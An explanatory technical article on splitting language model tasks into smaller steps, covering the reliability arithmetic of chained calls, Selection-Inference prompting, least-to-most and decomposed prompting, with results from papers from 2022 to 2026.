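# Splitting unreliable language model operations into smaller, more reliable steps

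## Why splitting a task can raise or lower reliability

A large language model that often fails at a job in one attempt may succeed when someone divides the job into steps and handles each step with a separate model request or ordinary code. This is usually called task decomposition, or simply a split. The alternative is a whole-task call, which is a single request for the entire job.

Splitting a task can lower reliability because it adds steps that can fail and handoffs where information can be lost. Researchers have measured both gains and losses.

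### Model calls and why their results vary

A model call is one request to a model, which receives a text called the prompt and returns a continuation of it. The prompt may contain only a question, or it may begin with a few worked examples, which are similar questions with written-out answers whose pattern the model then follows. The context is all the text available to the model as it produces an answer, including the prompt, any earlier conversation and whatever the model has already written. A new call has a fresh context if it receives only what someone gives it and none of the earlier work.

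The text in a model's context affects what the model can do. OpenAI's developer guide *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. The sentence prompts the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Later reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being prompted, because their training rewards it.

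The same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A model writes in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make the software always take the most likely token instead, but results still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents that in reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

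Results on the same task vary enough between runs to matter. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent, a model that works through a task over many calls using tools, five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the same inconsistency across 15 models and pointed out that an average score hides the kind of failure. A model that scores 60% might solve the same six tasks in ten every time, in which case repetition changes nothing. It might instead solve each task six times in ten, and then asking again may be enough, provided there is a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

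Voting means asking the model several times and keeping the most common answer. When the votes are the final answers of several whole-task calls, the method is called self-consistency. It does little against correlated errors, which are mistakes that repeated calls tend to share.

### The principle and its arithmetic

OpenAI's guide contains an early statement of the principle. According to the guide, the techniques it surveys work mainly by "decomposing unreliable operations into smaller, more reliable operations". Its example is Selection-Inference prompting, which separates choosing the relevant facts from drawing a conclusion. In a small demonstration based on the board game Clue, a model given five clues could not determine whether Colonel Mustard was in the observatory with the candlestick, although two of the clues together settle it. It answered correctly when prompted to mark the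 relevant clues, combine them, and only then choose an answer. All of this happened in one call, so the demonstration is strictly a structured chain of thought and not a split. OpenAI expected smaller gains on problems that need few steps.

When every step must succeed, splitting a task raises reliability only if the steps are sufficiently more reliable than the original call. For example, if a single call completes a task 60% of the time, a chain of four equally reliable steps needs a success rate above 88% per step (the fourth root of 0.60) to do better. A step's success rate here is the probability that it comes out right given that its input is right, and the chain's success rate is the product of the four. At 95% per step, the chain succeeds 81% of the time. This falls to 52% at 85% per step, which is worse than the single call even though each step is far more reliable than that call.

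For any number of steps *n*, the break-even rate is the *n*-th root of the whole-task success rate:

| Steps in the chain | Whole-task call succeeds 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Splitting a call that already works nine times in ten leaves very little room for errors in the smaller steps. Long chains need very reliable steps even when the original call works less often. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a model compute a cryptographic checksum through 196 dependent operations. At a success rate of 99% per step, only about 14% of runs would be expected to succeed. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a checksum and 21 of those were correct, which corresponds to a step rate of nearly 99.8%. Another 71 runs on that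 service, some of them aborted development runs, produced no checksum.

The table assumes that every step is equally reliable. Steps of 99%, 99%, 99% and 55% also average 88%, but their product is 53%, and no chain of necessary steps can be more reliable than its weakest step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but in the larger puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting did not correct those moves, because the repeated calls agreed on the same wrong one.

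Handoffs, the points where one step passes its results to the next, can also lower reliability. Four steps have three handoffs. If each handoff preserves what the next step needs 98% of the time, the reliability of the 81% chain drops to 77%. At 90%, it drops to 59%, and the chain loses its advantage. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this tradeoff mathematically in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, a step becomes more likely to fail as the context fills up, so splitting helps when starting afresh prevents more failures than the handoffs add. They argue that published studies disagree about splitting largely because each one holds some of these quantities fixed and lets others vary. The handoff loss also depends on how results are passed on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss to summaries of summaries, and finds that it goes away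 when agents write each summary from the full record.

### Four ways a split can help

Splitting a task does not by itself make it more reliable. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) describes an agent that fails at a constant rate for every minute the work would take a human. If such an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. It is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row, so splitting the task doesn't change its chance of success. Splitting raises reliability only if the steps are more reliable than the same stretches of work were inside the single call. This can happen in four ways.

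Each smaller step may be easier for a model than the combined operation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly look up the number assigned to a word and add it to a running total. The models were much more accurate when they did only the lookup or only the addition than when they did both.

Splitting a task can also give each step a shorter context, which can make the step more reliable. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Padding did not always hurt, however, and Google's Gemini did slightly better on school mathematics with blank space added than without it. All the models in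 that test are several generations old. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that it then made more new ones, although reasoning models resisted the effect. A fresh context removes such errors, but it can also remove earlier reasoning that the model needs. In the checksum experiment, success collapsed when that reasoning was missing.

A model also spends less reasoning on each problem when it receives several at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put ten of them into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The questions were unrelated, so an error in one could not spread to the others, and the drop was larger than independent errors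 would explain. Across the models tested, the typical trend implies that each of ten questions gets less than a third of the reasoning it would get alone. Questions that need long reasoning are affected most. Asking each question in a separate call restores the reasoning but uses more tokens.

Lastly, a split creates places to check the work. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a step's output. With a perfect verifier and one retry per step, the four steps rise from 85% to almost 98% each and the chain from 52% to 91%, as long as the second attempt does not repeat the first one's mistake. One verified retry would also take the whole-task call from 60% to 84%, but it would repeat the entire task instead of a single step. There is some evidence that the boundaries between steps are themselves useful. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026)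 had models write their reasoning as separate thoughts, find the faulty one and resume from the last correct thought. This procedure gained 15% to 31%, more than it did on unbroken reasoning, but this was with a verifier that always judged answers correctly, and real verifiers are less dependable.

### Why experiments struggle to tell them apart

A developer who splits a task usually changes several things at once. Each call gets a simpler instruction, less text and its own allowance of reasoning, and the developer adds checks between the steps. If accuracy rises, the developer knows that the combination works but not which change was responsible, so anyone who copies the design may keep the expensive part and drop the effective one.

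An experiment that varies context length also partly tests the effect of computation, because adding text to a prompt can shorten the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of the model Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and that longer prompts shortened it by up to 50%.

Better designs hold some factor constant. Sinha and colleagues kept the length of the record constant and varied only the share of errors in it, which separates the harm done by length from the harm done by past mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé compared two designs that both restarted from the current position. One allowed a single move per call, and the other let the model make as many moves as it could before each restart. One move per call generally worked better, except with GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles, so shortening the context was not the whole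 explanation. However, giving each move its own call leaves extra computation as a possible cause. An equal-budget comparison controls for this by giving the split system and the whole-task call the same number of tokens.

### When a wrong step does no harm

The product rule assumes that a single wrong step ruins the result, but in some tasks the final answer can still be right. In OpenAI's Clue demonstration, the model misreported one of the two decisive clues and still chose the right answer.

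Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often an error in one step makes the final answer wrong. They took problems that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its written reasoning and made it continue from there. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in versions of the reasoning model R1. On school mathematics, they gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning left the planted error uncorrected. A model can probably recover more easily from errors planted in problems it can already solve than from its own mistakes in problems it finds hard. Still, if half of all wrong steps did no harm, four steps that are each 85%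 reliable would succeed about 73% of the time instead of 52%.

Averages can mislead in the same direction. Suppose the four steps always work on half of the tasks, and each works 70% of the time on the other half. The average step rate is again 85%, but the chain succeeds on 62% of tasks. A mixture like this may be one reason Ord had to revise the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the failure rate fell as a task went on for every model examined, so agents finish very long tasks more often than the simple product predicts.

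Splitting a task can remove this tolerance. Jia and Mu's model could work out the answer another way after the corrupted step because it still had the original question in its context. In Pushkin and Abbé's one-move-per-call design, the next call received only the current position of the pieces, so if that position was wrong, the model could not detect the mistake from its context.

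## Selection-Inference prompting for logic problems

Selection-Inference prompting, the example in OpenAI's guide, solves a logic puzzle by alternating between model calls that select statements and calls that draw a conclusion from them. Three researchers at DeepMind introduced the method in 2022. Their models are long out of date, but the researchers measured selection and inference separately, so their results show which step was difficult.

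### What the models got wrong

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) first looked for where logical reasoning broke down. They tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. The largest model has 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The models did well when a conclusion followed directly from the statements in the prompt, but their accuracy dropped as the number of deductions grew. On the 38 tasks with multiple-choice answers, the 280-billion-parameter model scored only 13.6% above chance on average. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but size helped less on logic than on other language tasks.

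Irrelevant facts caused errors too. One set of questions required the models to link facts, for example to work out who someone's father was and then when he died. The models answered 13.6% of these questions correctly on average when the prompt contained only the question, and 35.6% when it also included just the relevant facts. When it instead included Wikipedia paragraphs that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, they answered 1.5% correctly.

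These results suggested that a model could often draw the right conclusion if something else first put the right facts in front of it.

### How the loop works

The method assumes that each puzzle comes with a context, which is a list of facts and rules that contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, usually along with some distractors.

Each round begins with selection. The model receives some worked examples, the whole context and the question, but it does not write anything. Instead, the software takes each statement in the context and calculates how probable the model considers it as the next piece of text:

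score(*x*) = Σ log P(token | *p*, *C*, *q*, *s*), summed over the tokens of statement *x*

Here *p* stands for the worked examples, *C* for the current context, *q* for the question and *s* for the statements already selected in this round. The software adds the statement with the highest score to *s* and repeats the calculation. On puzzles with rules, it picks a rule and then one or two facts to go with it. The researchers chose this procedure because the model often made up facts when it wrote the selection freely. With scoring, it can't make up facts at this step because every candidate comes from the context.

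The inference call then receives a new prompt with worked examples of single deductions and the selected statements, but without the question, the rest of the puzzle or the earlier rounds. The software keeps the first sentence the model writes and adds it to the puzzle's context, where later rounds can select it. After a fixed number of rounds, the last conclusion becomes the answer.

One of the researchers' puzzles, slightly reworded, has three facts: the rabbit is young, the squirrel likes the rabbit, and the lion likes the squirrel. It also has six rules, mostly about chasing, eating and being young. The task is to decide whether the statement "The lion is not nice" is true. A correct run takes two rounds:

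| Round | Statements selected | Conclusion added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that likes the squirrel is rough. The lion likes the squirrel. | The lion is rough. |
| 2 | All rough things are nice. The lion is rough. | The lion is nice. |

The last conclusion contradicts the statement, so the answer is "false". In the second round, the input to the inference call includes neither the question nor anything about the squirrel. The call only has to apply one rule to one fact.

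A round can also fail by drawing a correct but irrelevant conclusion. Under another rule in this puzzle, anything that likes the rabbit also chases it. If the first round selected that rule, it would conclude that the squirrel chases the rabbit, which doesn't help with the question about the lion. With only two rounds, the system would then run out of rounds before reaching the answer.

### Results on ten tasks

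Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten of the 50 tasks. Five came from bAbI, a collection of very short stories and puzzles, and five from ProofWriter, which consists of puzzles like the one about the lion. ProofWriter groups its puzzles by depth, the number of deductions needed, up to a maximum of five. The researchers used Selection-Inference with a Gopher model of 7 billion parameters and compared it with that model and the largest one working in a single call:

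| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 280-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | not reported |

With selection and inference split into separate steps, the small model outperformed a model 40 times its size. The comparison with chain of thought is the most informative, because those prompts contained the same worked examples with selection and inference written together. However, Selection-Inference makes many more requests to the model, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

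The 2.94% is a poor measure of the small model's ability, because an answer counted as correct only if the first sentence the model wrote matched the expected text exactly. The researchers also ran a multiple-choice version, which took whichever possible answer the model gave the highest probability. The same small model, still without any split, scored 57.31%. Guessing would give about 35% on these tasks, because the ProofWriter answers are true or false and the bAbI tasks have four or six possible answers. The model therefore often ranked the right answer highest but rarely wrote it in the required form.

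Much of the apparent rise from 2.94% to 58.75% thus comes from getting the model to produce a usable answer. The gain over the multiple-choice score is only 1.4 percentage points. The researchers found this difference statistically significant and noted that Selection-Inference had to write its answers, which is harder than choosing from a list.

On ProofWriter, however, the researchers scored those written answers leniently, counting a statement as true if the system derived it and as false otherwise. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), a follow-up by two of the three researchers, reports that every ProofWriter statement has a negated counterpart, so a system that derived nothing would be right about half the time. Selection-Inference averaged 57.93%. Chain of thought with the same model averaged 15.73%, far below what this rule would give a system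 that derived nothing, so the researchers evidently scored chain of thought differently.

This also affects the main comparison. If the ten tasks count equally and these averages cover all five ProofWriter tasks, chain of thought scored about 67% on the five bAbI tasks and Selection-Inference about 60%. The overall advantage of Selection-Inference would then come entirely from ProofWriter, where the scoring favored it.

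Some of the individual results are more convincing. Selection-Inference was the only method to score 100% on bAbI's deduction task, with questions such as what Emily is afraid of if Emily is a cat and cats are afraid of wolves. It also did best on the ProofWriter puzzles that needed at most one deduction, but its lead shrank as the puzzles needed more deductions.

### Selection remained the hard part

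The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one for selection and one for inference, by training them further on examples from ProofWriter puzzles with known proofs.

The inference copy passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection copy trained for 40,000 steps over 50 hours. It chose exactly the right statements more than 80% of the time for most puzzle depths, but did worse on puzzles that needed more deductions. Together, the two copies raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%.

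Splitting the task into selection and inference leaves the hard part in selection, which requires planning. An inference call only has to apply the rule it receives. In a five-step puzzle, the first selection call has to find a deduction that will still be useful four steps later, and many other valid deductions don't help solve the puzzle. To choose well, the model needs some idea of the whole proof. The selection call also receives every distractor in the puzzle, while the inference call receives only the selected statements.

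### A fixed number of rounds

The original system had no way to detect when it had finished. On ProofWriter, the researchers ran it for exactly as many rounds as each puzzle needed, with one round for puzzles that needed no deduction. Someone with a new puzzle would not know how many rounds it needed.

When the number of rounds is fixed, repeating a step can also keep the system from reaching the answer. In one three-step puzzle, the fine-tuned system had to work out whether a lion visits a mouse. It correctly concluded that the lion chases the mouse and then that the lion is green. In the last round it selected the same rule and fact again, which only repeated the conclusion that the lion is green, so it never used the rule that green things visit the mouse.

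The system can recover from this kind of mistake if it has extra rounds. When asked for the color of a lion named Greg, it first concluded that swans are often gray, which fitted the facts but did not help. In the next round it used a white lion named Brian to conclude that lions are often white, and then reached the right answer. Extra rounds improved accuracy on one-step puzzles but helped less on two-step puzzles, because the system tended to repeat its selections.

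A useless conclusion does little damage because it only adds a line to the context, but a false one is more serious because later rounds can build on it. The original system had no verifier, so false conclusions stayed in the context. The researchers left this problem for future work.

### Adding a stopping rule and search

Creswell and Shanahan added two components to the loop. They used a newer model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each job.

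The first addition is a stopping rule called the halter. After each round, it receives the latest conclusion and the question, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". If it returns "unknown", the system runs another round, up to a set limit. The halter does not receive the puzzle's facts and rules, so it cannot solve the puzzle by itself. When the researchers gave it the conclusions of correct proofs, it was right almost every time.

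The second addition is a search over possible proofs. The system generates several candidates for the next round instead of committing to one selection. Another copy of the model scores them, and the system continues with the best few. The researchers trained this scorer on correct partial proofs and on copies in which they had replaced one supporting statement with a random one. They counted a step as correct only if it was valid and part of the shortest proof, so the scorer learned to reject useless steps as well as false ones.

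They compared this system with two alternatives. One wrote the proof and the answer in a single call. The other wrote the proof without separating selection from inference, and the halter then worked out the answer. The table shows accuracy on ProofWriter by depth:

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one call | 70.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
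| Unsplit proof, then halter | 97.0% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% | 79.9% |
| Unsplit proof, halter and search | 98.7% | 96.0% | 90.3% | 56.8% | 85.4% |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 98.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 38.4% | 78.3% |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 99.4% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 63.4% | 88.1% |

Separating selection from inference did not improve accuracy by itself. With the halter but no search, the split system scored 78.3% and the unsplit system 79.9%. Moving the final answer into its own call raised the unsplit system's accuracy from 65.4% to 79.9%. The split did seem to make search more effective, since search added almost ten percentage points to the split system's accuracy and about half as much to the unsplit system's.

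The single call's 60.4% at depth 5 is only about 10 points above what it could expect from guessing, since it always gave an answer. The systems with a halter could instead return "unknown", which counted as wrong. When the researchers left out the puzzles on which their system returned "unknown", its accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth.

The results by depth also show a limit of the product rule. Selection-Inference with the halter solved 98.3% of the one-step puzzles. If every round were that reliable, it would solve 92% of the five-step puzzles, but it solved 38.4%, which corresponds to about 83% reliability per round. The rounds were less reliable in deeper puzzles, as expected if each selection depends on a longer plan. Search raised reliability to about 91% per round, still well below the one-step rate.

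### In what sense the trace is causal

A Selection-Inference run records what was selected and concluded in each round. Creswell and colleagues call this trace causal, meaning that the answer depends on the recorded steps. They argue that the inference call cannot settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to match, because it receives neither the question nor the rest of the puzzle. In an ordinary chain of thought, the question remains in the context, so the model can reach an answer that its written reasoning does not support.

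The follow-up defines a trace as connected if every selected statement either comes from the original puzzle or is an earlier conclusion. A connected trace is also valid if every conclusion follows logically from the statements selected for it. The system is designed to guarantee that traces are connected. In the fine-tuned versions, the selection model writes only labels such as "sent 3", and the software replaces each label with the corresponding statement. The inference model can still make mistakes, so the traces are not guaranteed to be valid.

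One of the traces in the original paper contains an invalid deduction. The system selected a rule that Erin is white if she is smart and rough, along with the facts that she is green and rough. It then concluded that she is white, although nothing it had selected established that she is smart. The final answer was still correct because another rule in the puzzle makes all rough things white. Because the trace records this step, a reader can find the error by checking it.

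Creswell and Shanahan tested whether answers depended on proofs by deleting the facts from ProofWriter puzzles and leaving only the rules, which made a valid proof impossible. The accuracy of Selection-Inference with the halter fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it now returned "unknown". The system that wrote proof and answer in one call still scored 61.2%, only about four points less than with the facts, so its answers evidently depended very little on its proofs.

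A similar test used multiple-choice science questions and replaced each question's supporting facts with those of another question. Selection-Inference answered 9.4% correctly, and the single model call answered 30.0% correctly. Researchers later ran a more direct test on systems that answer subquestions, altering the stated reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

On a harder version of the science questions, which included irrelevant facts, the unsplit system scored 76.2% and Selection-Inference 72.9% with search and the halter. But the unsplit system used made-up facts in 40% of the problems, while Selection-Inference used none. A user who needs to check the reasoning may prefer Selection-Inference despite its slightly lower accuracy.

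The causal structure still has a gap because the selection call receives the question, so the model may select statements that lead to an answer it already rates as likely. The trace would then be connected, and perhaps valid, but it would omit facts that support a different answer. In a puzzle about a rhinoceros's color, for example, the facts included a green rhinoceros and two white ones. The system chose the green one as its evidence, though the trace at least shows that choice.

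### The same method with newer models

He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, reran Selection-Inference with models from 2024 on ProofWriter's deepest puzzles. They checked the proofs by hand and counted an answer only if every step leading to it was valid. They also tested their own method, LogicTree, which divides selection further:

| Model | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
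| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 55.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 68.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.5% | 61.7% | 95.8% |

Selection-Inference still helped the weakest model slightly, but it made the two stronger ones worse. On a set of puzzles about fictional characters, however, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.0% to 91.5%.

He and Roy attribute the failures to what is passed from one round to the next. Each selection call receives a growing list of facts with no indication of which one the system was working from. It often either combines a rule with facts that do not fit, so the inference call produces nothing, or repeats an earlier deduction. The system had up to ten rounds per puzzle and lost many of them this way.

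LogicTree gives each call a narrower question. It starts from one fact and prompts the model for the rules that fact could trigger. Another call then tries to apply one of those rules. If the rule needs a second fact, a further call looks for it among the facts already known. Ordinary code plans the search. It keeps a list of everything derived so far, rejects duplicates, and goes back to try another branch when one fails. Only the call that checks whether the proof is complete receives the statement to be proved.

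With GPT-4o, LogicTree used about 24 calls per ProofWriter puzzle and Selection-Inference used about 19, so the improvement did not come simply from making many more calls. Removing the shared list of derived facts lowered LogicTree's accuracy from 97.0% to 90.0%.

Another approach has the model translate the puzzle into a formal language and leaves both selection and inference to a logic solver. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 53.70% of ProofWriter puzzles when answering directly, 72.67% with chain of thought, and 99.67% when it wrote several translations and the method took a vote among the solver's answers. Voting was not essential on puzzles this simple, since GPT-4, an older model, reached 97.7% with a single translation.

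### Where models stand in 2026

Current models do much better on these puzzles even without a split, although results vary. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five of the smaller and cheaper current models on ProofWriter. The models averaged 83.2% when answering directly and 87.0% with chain of thought. The direct scores ranged from 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 96.4% for GPT-5 Nano. Translating the whole puzzle for a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, raised the average to 97.2%.

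They also tested a system that checks a proof one step at a time. The model proposes a proof and states which facts each step relies on. The theorem prover checks whether each step follows from those facts, and the system discards any step the prover cannot confirm. If the model answers "uncertain", the prover tries to complete the proof from the original facts and the confirmed steps. The system averaged 96.8% on ProofWriter, about the same as translating the whole puzzle.

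On a harder set of puzzles that need six to nine deductions, the step-by-step system averaged 78.8%, compared with 71.5% for translating the whole puzzle and 65.0% for chain of thought. A single mistranslated statement can spoil a translation of the whole puzzle, but it affects only one step when the system checks each step separately.

The errors resemble those of 2022. Across three sets of puzzles, the prover confirmed 93% of the steps the models proposed. But when the correct answer was "true" or "false", the models answered "uncertain" more than a quarter of the time, and they rarely gave the opposite answer. Their deductions were usually sound, but they stopped before completing the proof. On the harder puzzles, the unfinished proofs were about half as long as the successful ones.

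Irrelevant rules are still a problem for some models. In *QMFOL*, a 2026 benchmark of generated logic puzzles, adding 20 irrelevant rules to each puzzle lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 76.74% to 50.35%. Stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, lost less accuracy.

ProofWriter is no longer a demanding test. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) calls ProofWriter's five-step maximum shallow and uses much longer proofs, in which every fact and rule is necessary.

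Longer proofs also give models more opportunities for local mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking formal proofs. The best models did well on the basic tasks, but none could solve the hardest ones reliably. Models often included a faulty deduction in a proof but rejected the same deduction when given it alone. Checking each step in a separate call can therefore still catch errors that a model makes while writing a whole proof.

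## Least-to-most prompting and nested problems

In Selection-Inference, the hard part was choosing each deduction before the rest of the proof existed. In least-to-most prompting, the model plans first by listing the subproblems, then solves them in order, using each answer in the next step. The original experiments date from 2022, but researchers are still measuring how much nested work a model can do in one call.

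### Solving subproblems in order

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) presents a method for problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt. The first call shows the model example problems broken into subproblems and asks it to break down the new problem in the same way. The software then asks the model to solve the subproblems one at a time, ending with the original problem. Each of these calls includes some worked solutions, the earlier subproblems with the model's answers, and the next subproblem.

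Their best-known test used SCAN, a set of more than 20,000 artificial commands that a model must translate into actions. In SCAN, "around" means turning and acting four times, and "opposite" means turning twice before acting. For the command "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", the model listed the first four lines of this table as subproblems and then answered each line in turn:

| Command | Answer |
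|---|---|
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump around left | (turn left, jump) × 4 |
| jump around left thrice | (turn left, jump) × 4 × 3 |
| walk opposite right | turn right × 2, walk |
| the whole command | (turn left, jump) × 4 × 3, then turn right × 2, walk |

Written out in full, the answer has 27 actions.

In SCAN's hardest test, the correct action sequences are longer than those in its training set. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, solved 99.7% of these commands with least-to-most prompting but 16.2% with chain of thought. Two weaker models solved 76.0% and 60.7% with least-to-most prompting but none with chain of thought.

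Some of the failed chains of thought suggest why. For "run around left thrice", the model went straight to three repetitions of turning and running instead of the correct twelve. Least-to-most prompting makes "run around left" a subproblem, so its four repetitions are already in the context when the model gets to "thrice". The best model still failed on 13 commands, although its list of subproblems was correct every time. It miscounted repetitions in six of them and treated "after" as "and" in the other seven, which put the actions in the wrong order.

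The method also helped with joining the last letters of a list of words. On lists of 12 words, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0%, while chain of thought scored 31.8%, or 38.4% with more examples. The product rule fits these results well. The accuracy of least-to-most prompting fell from 94.0% on 4 words to 74.0% on 12, which corresponds to a roughly constant success rate of 97% to 98% per step.

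### How much people wrote by hand

The researchers did much of the work of splitting SCAN commands themselves. They wrote eight examples of how to break up a command and 14 translations intended to cover everything a SCAN command can mean. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), eight examples are enough because a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the commands. The model wrote its answers in a shorthand, which an ordinary script expanded into actions.

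The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translations but none of the eight examples of breaking up a command. The gap between 16.2% and 99.7% therefore reflects the extra examples as well as the separate calls. Training on SCAN is not an easy substitute for this prompting, since *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that trained models still lose accuracy as the required outputs grow.

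Least-to-most prompting gained much less on school mathematics, where problems have no such grammar. It scored 62.4%, compared with 60.9% for chain of thought, with both using a single call. The gain came from problems that needed at least five steps, while accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed once someone gave it the right subproblems, so the hard part was finding them. Examples for one kind of problem also did not carry over well to another, such as from mathematics to the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

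### Decomposed prompting and recursion

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. A planning call outputs the next subtask, and ordinary code sends it to the matching prompt. The answer goes back to the planning prompt, which is used to produce another subtask or stop. A subtask can be split further, or the code can pass it to ordinary software such as a search engine.

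A procedure can also call itself (recursion). To reverse a list, the planner splits it in half, has the same procedure reverse each half, and joins the results with the second half first. For "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", the reversed halves are "glasses, newspaper" and "bottle, laptop", which join to give "bottle, laptop, glasses, newspaper". The procedure keeps splitting longer lists until the pieces are short enough for the model to reverse with chain of thought.

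The examples in the prompts had three to five words, and the test lists had up to ten. With an older GPT-3 model, chain of thought did not generalise to longer lists at all, and the recursive version did much better. Putting the whole recursive procedure in a single prompt also failed, which Khot and colleagues attribute to the prompt becoming too long and convoluted. The next version of GPT-3 could reverse the lists without splitting the task.

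The two methods also pass on different amounts of information. Least-to-most prompting gives each call all the earlier answers, whereas decomposed prompting gives a subtask's prompt only that subtask. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how passing on less information can reduce accuracy by comparing two versions of the same chains of calls. In one, each call after the first received only the previous call's output. In the other, it also received the original problem. With a chain of four calls, Google's small open model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second.

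Results depended heavily on what a call was told to pass on. When one call in a chain of three had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", the same model scored 36.5 percentage points lower than when every call received the problem. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. If only one call can receive the problem again, the results suggest it should be the call just after the handoff that loses information. Giving the problem to the call before that handoff made all seven models slightly worse on these problems.

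### How many levels one call can handle

A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it outputs a token. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how this limit applies to nested tasks, and whether splitting them gets around it, in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (May 2026).

In Experiment 7, the researchers trained 120 small models, with 2 to 12 layers, on plans with subgoals inside other subgoals, up to two, four, six or eight levels deep. Each plan was a string of brackets, and at every closing bracket the model had to name the type of subgoal that had just ended. A plan counted as solved only if all 48 answers were right. All plans were the same length, regardless of depth.

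Software then split deeper plans into calls that each model could handle. For example, suppose goal A contains B, B contains C, and C contains D. With two levels per call, one call covers A and B, another covers B and C, and a third covers C and D. The reported results cover the 114 models whose designs had reliably learned the depths they were trained on. On average, these models solved at least 98.7% of the plans that were too deep for one call when the software split them, but at most 4% when given the whole plan in a single call. These splits were unusually clean because the software knew the plan's structure and no call needed another call's answer.

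The depth one call could handle increased with training depth and did not depend on the number of layers. Models trained on two levels could solve two-level plans at least half the time, and models trained on eight could do so for plans of nine to twelve levels. Splitting did not help in every run. In five of the six remaining runs, all with the same two-layer design, one call could handle only a single level, which was too shallow for the split to work.

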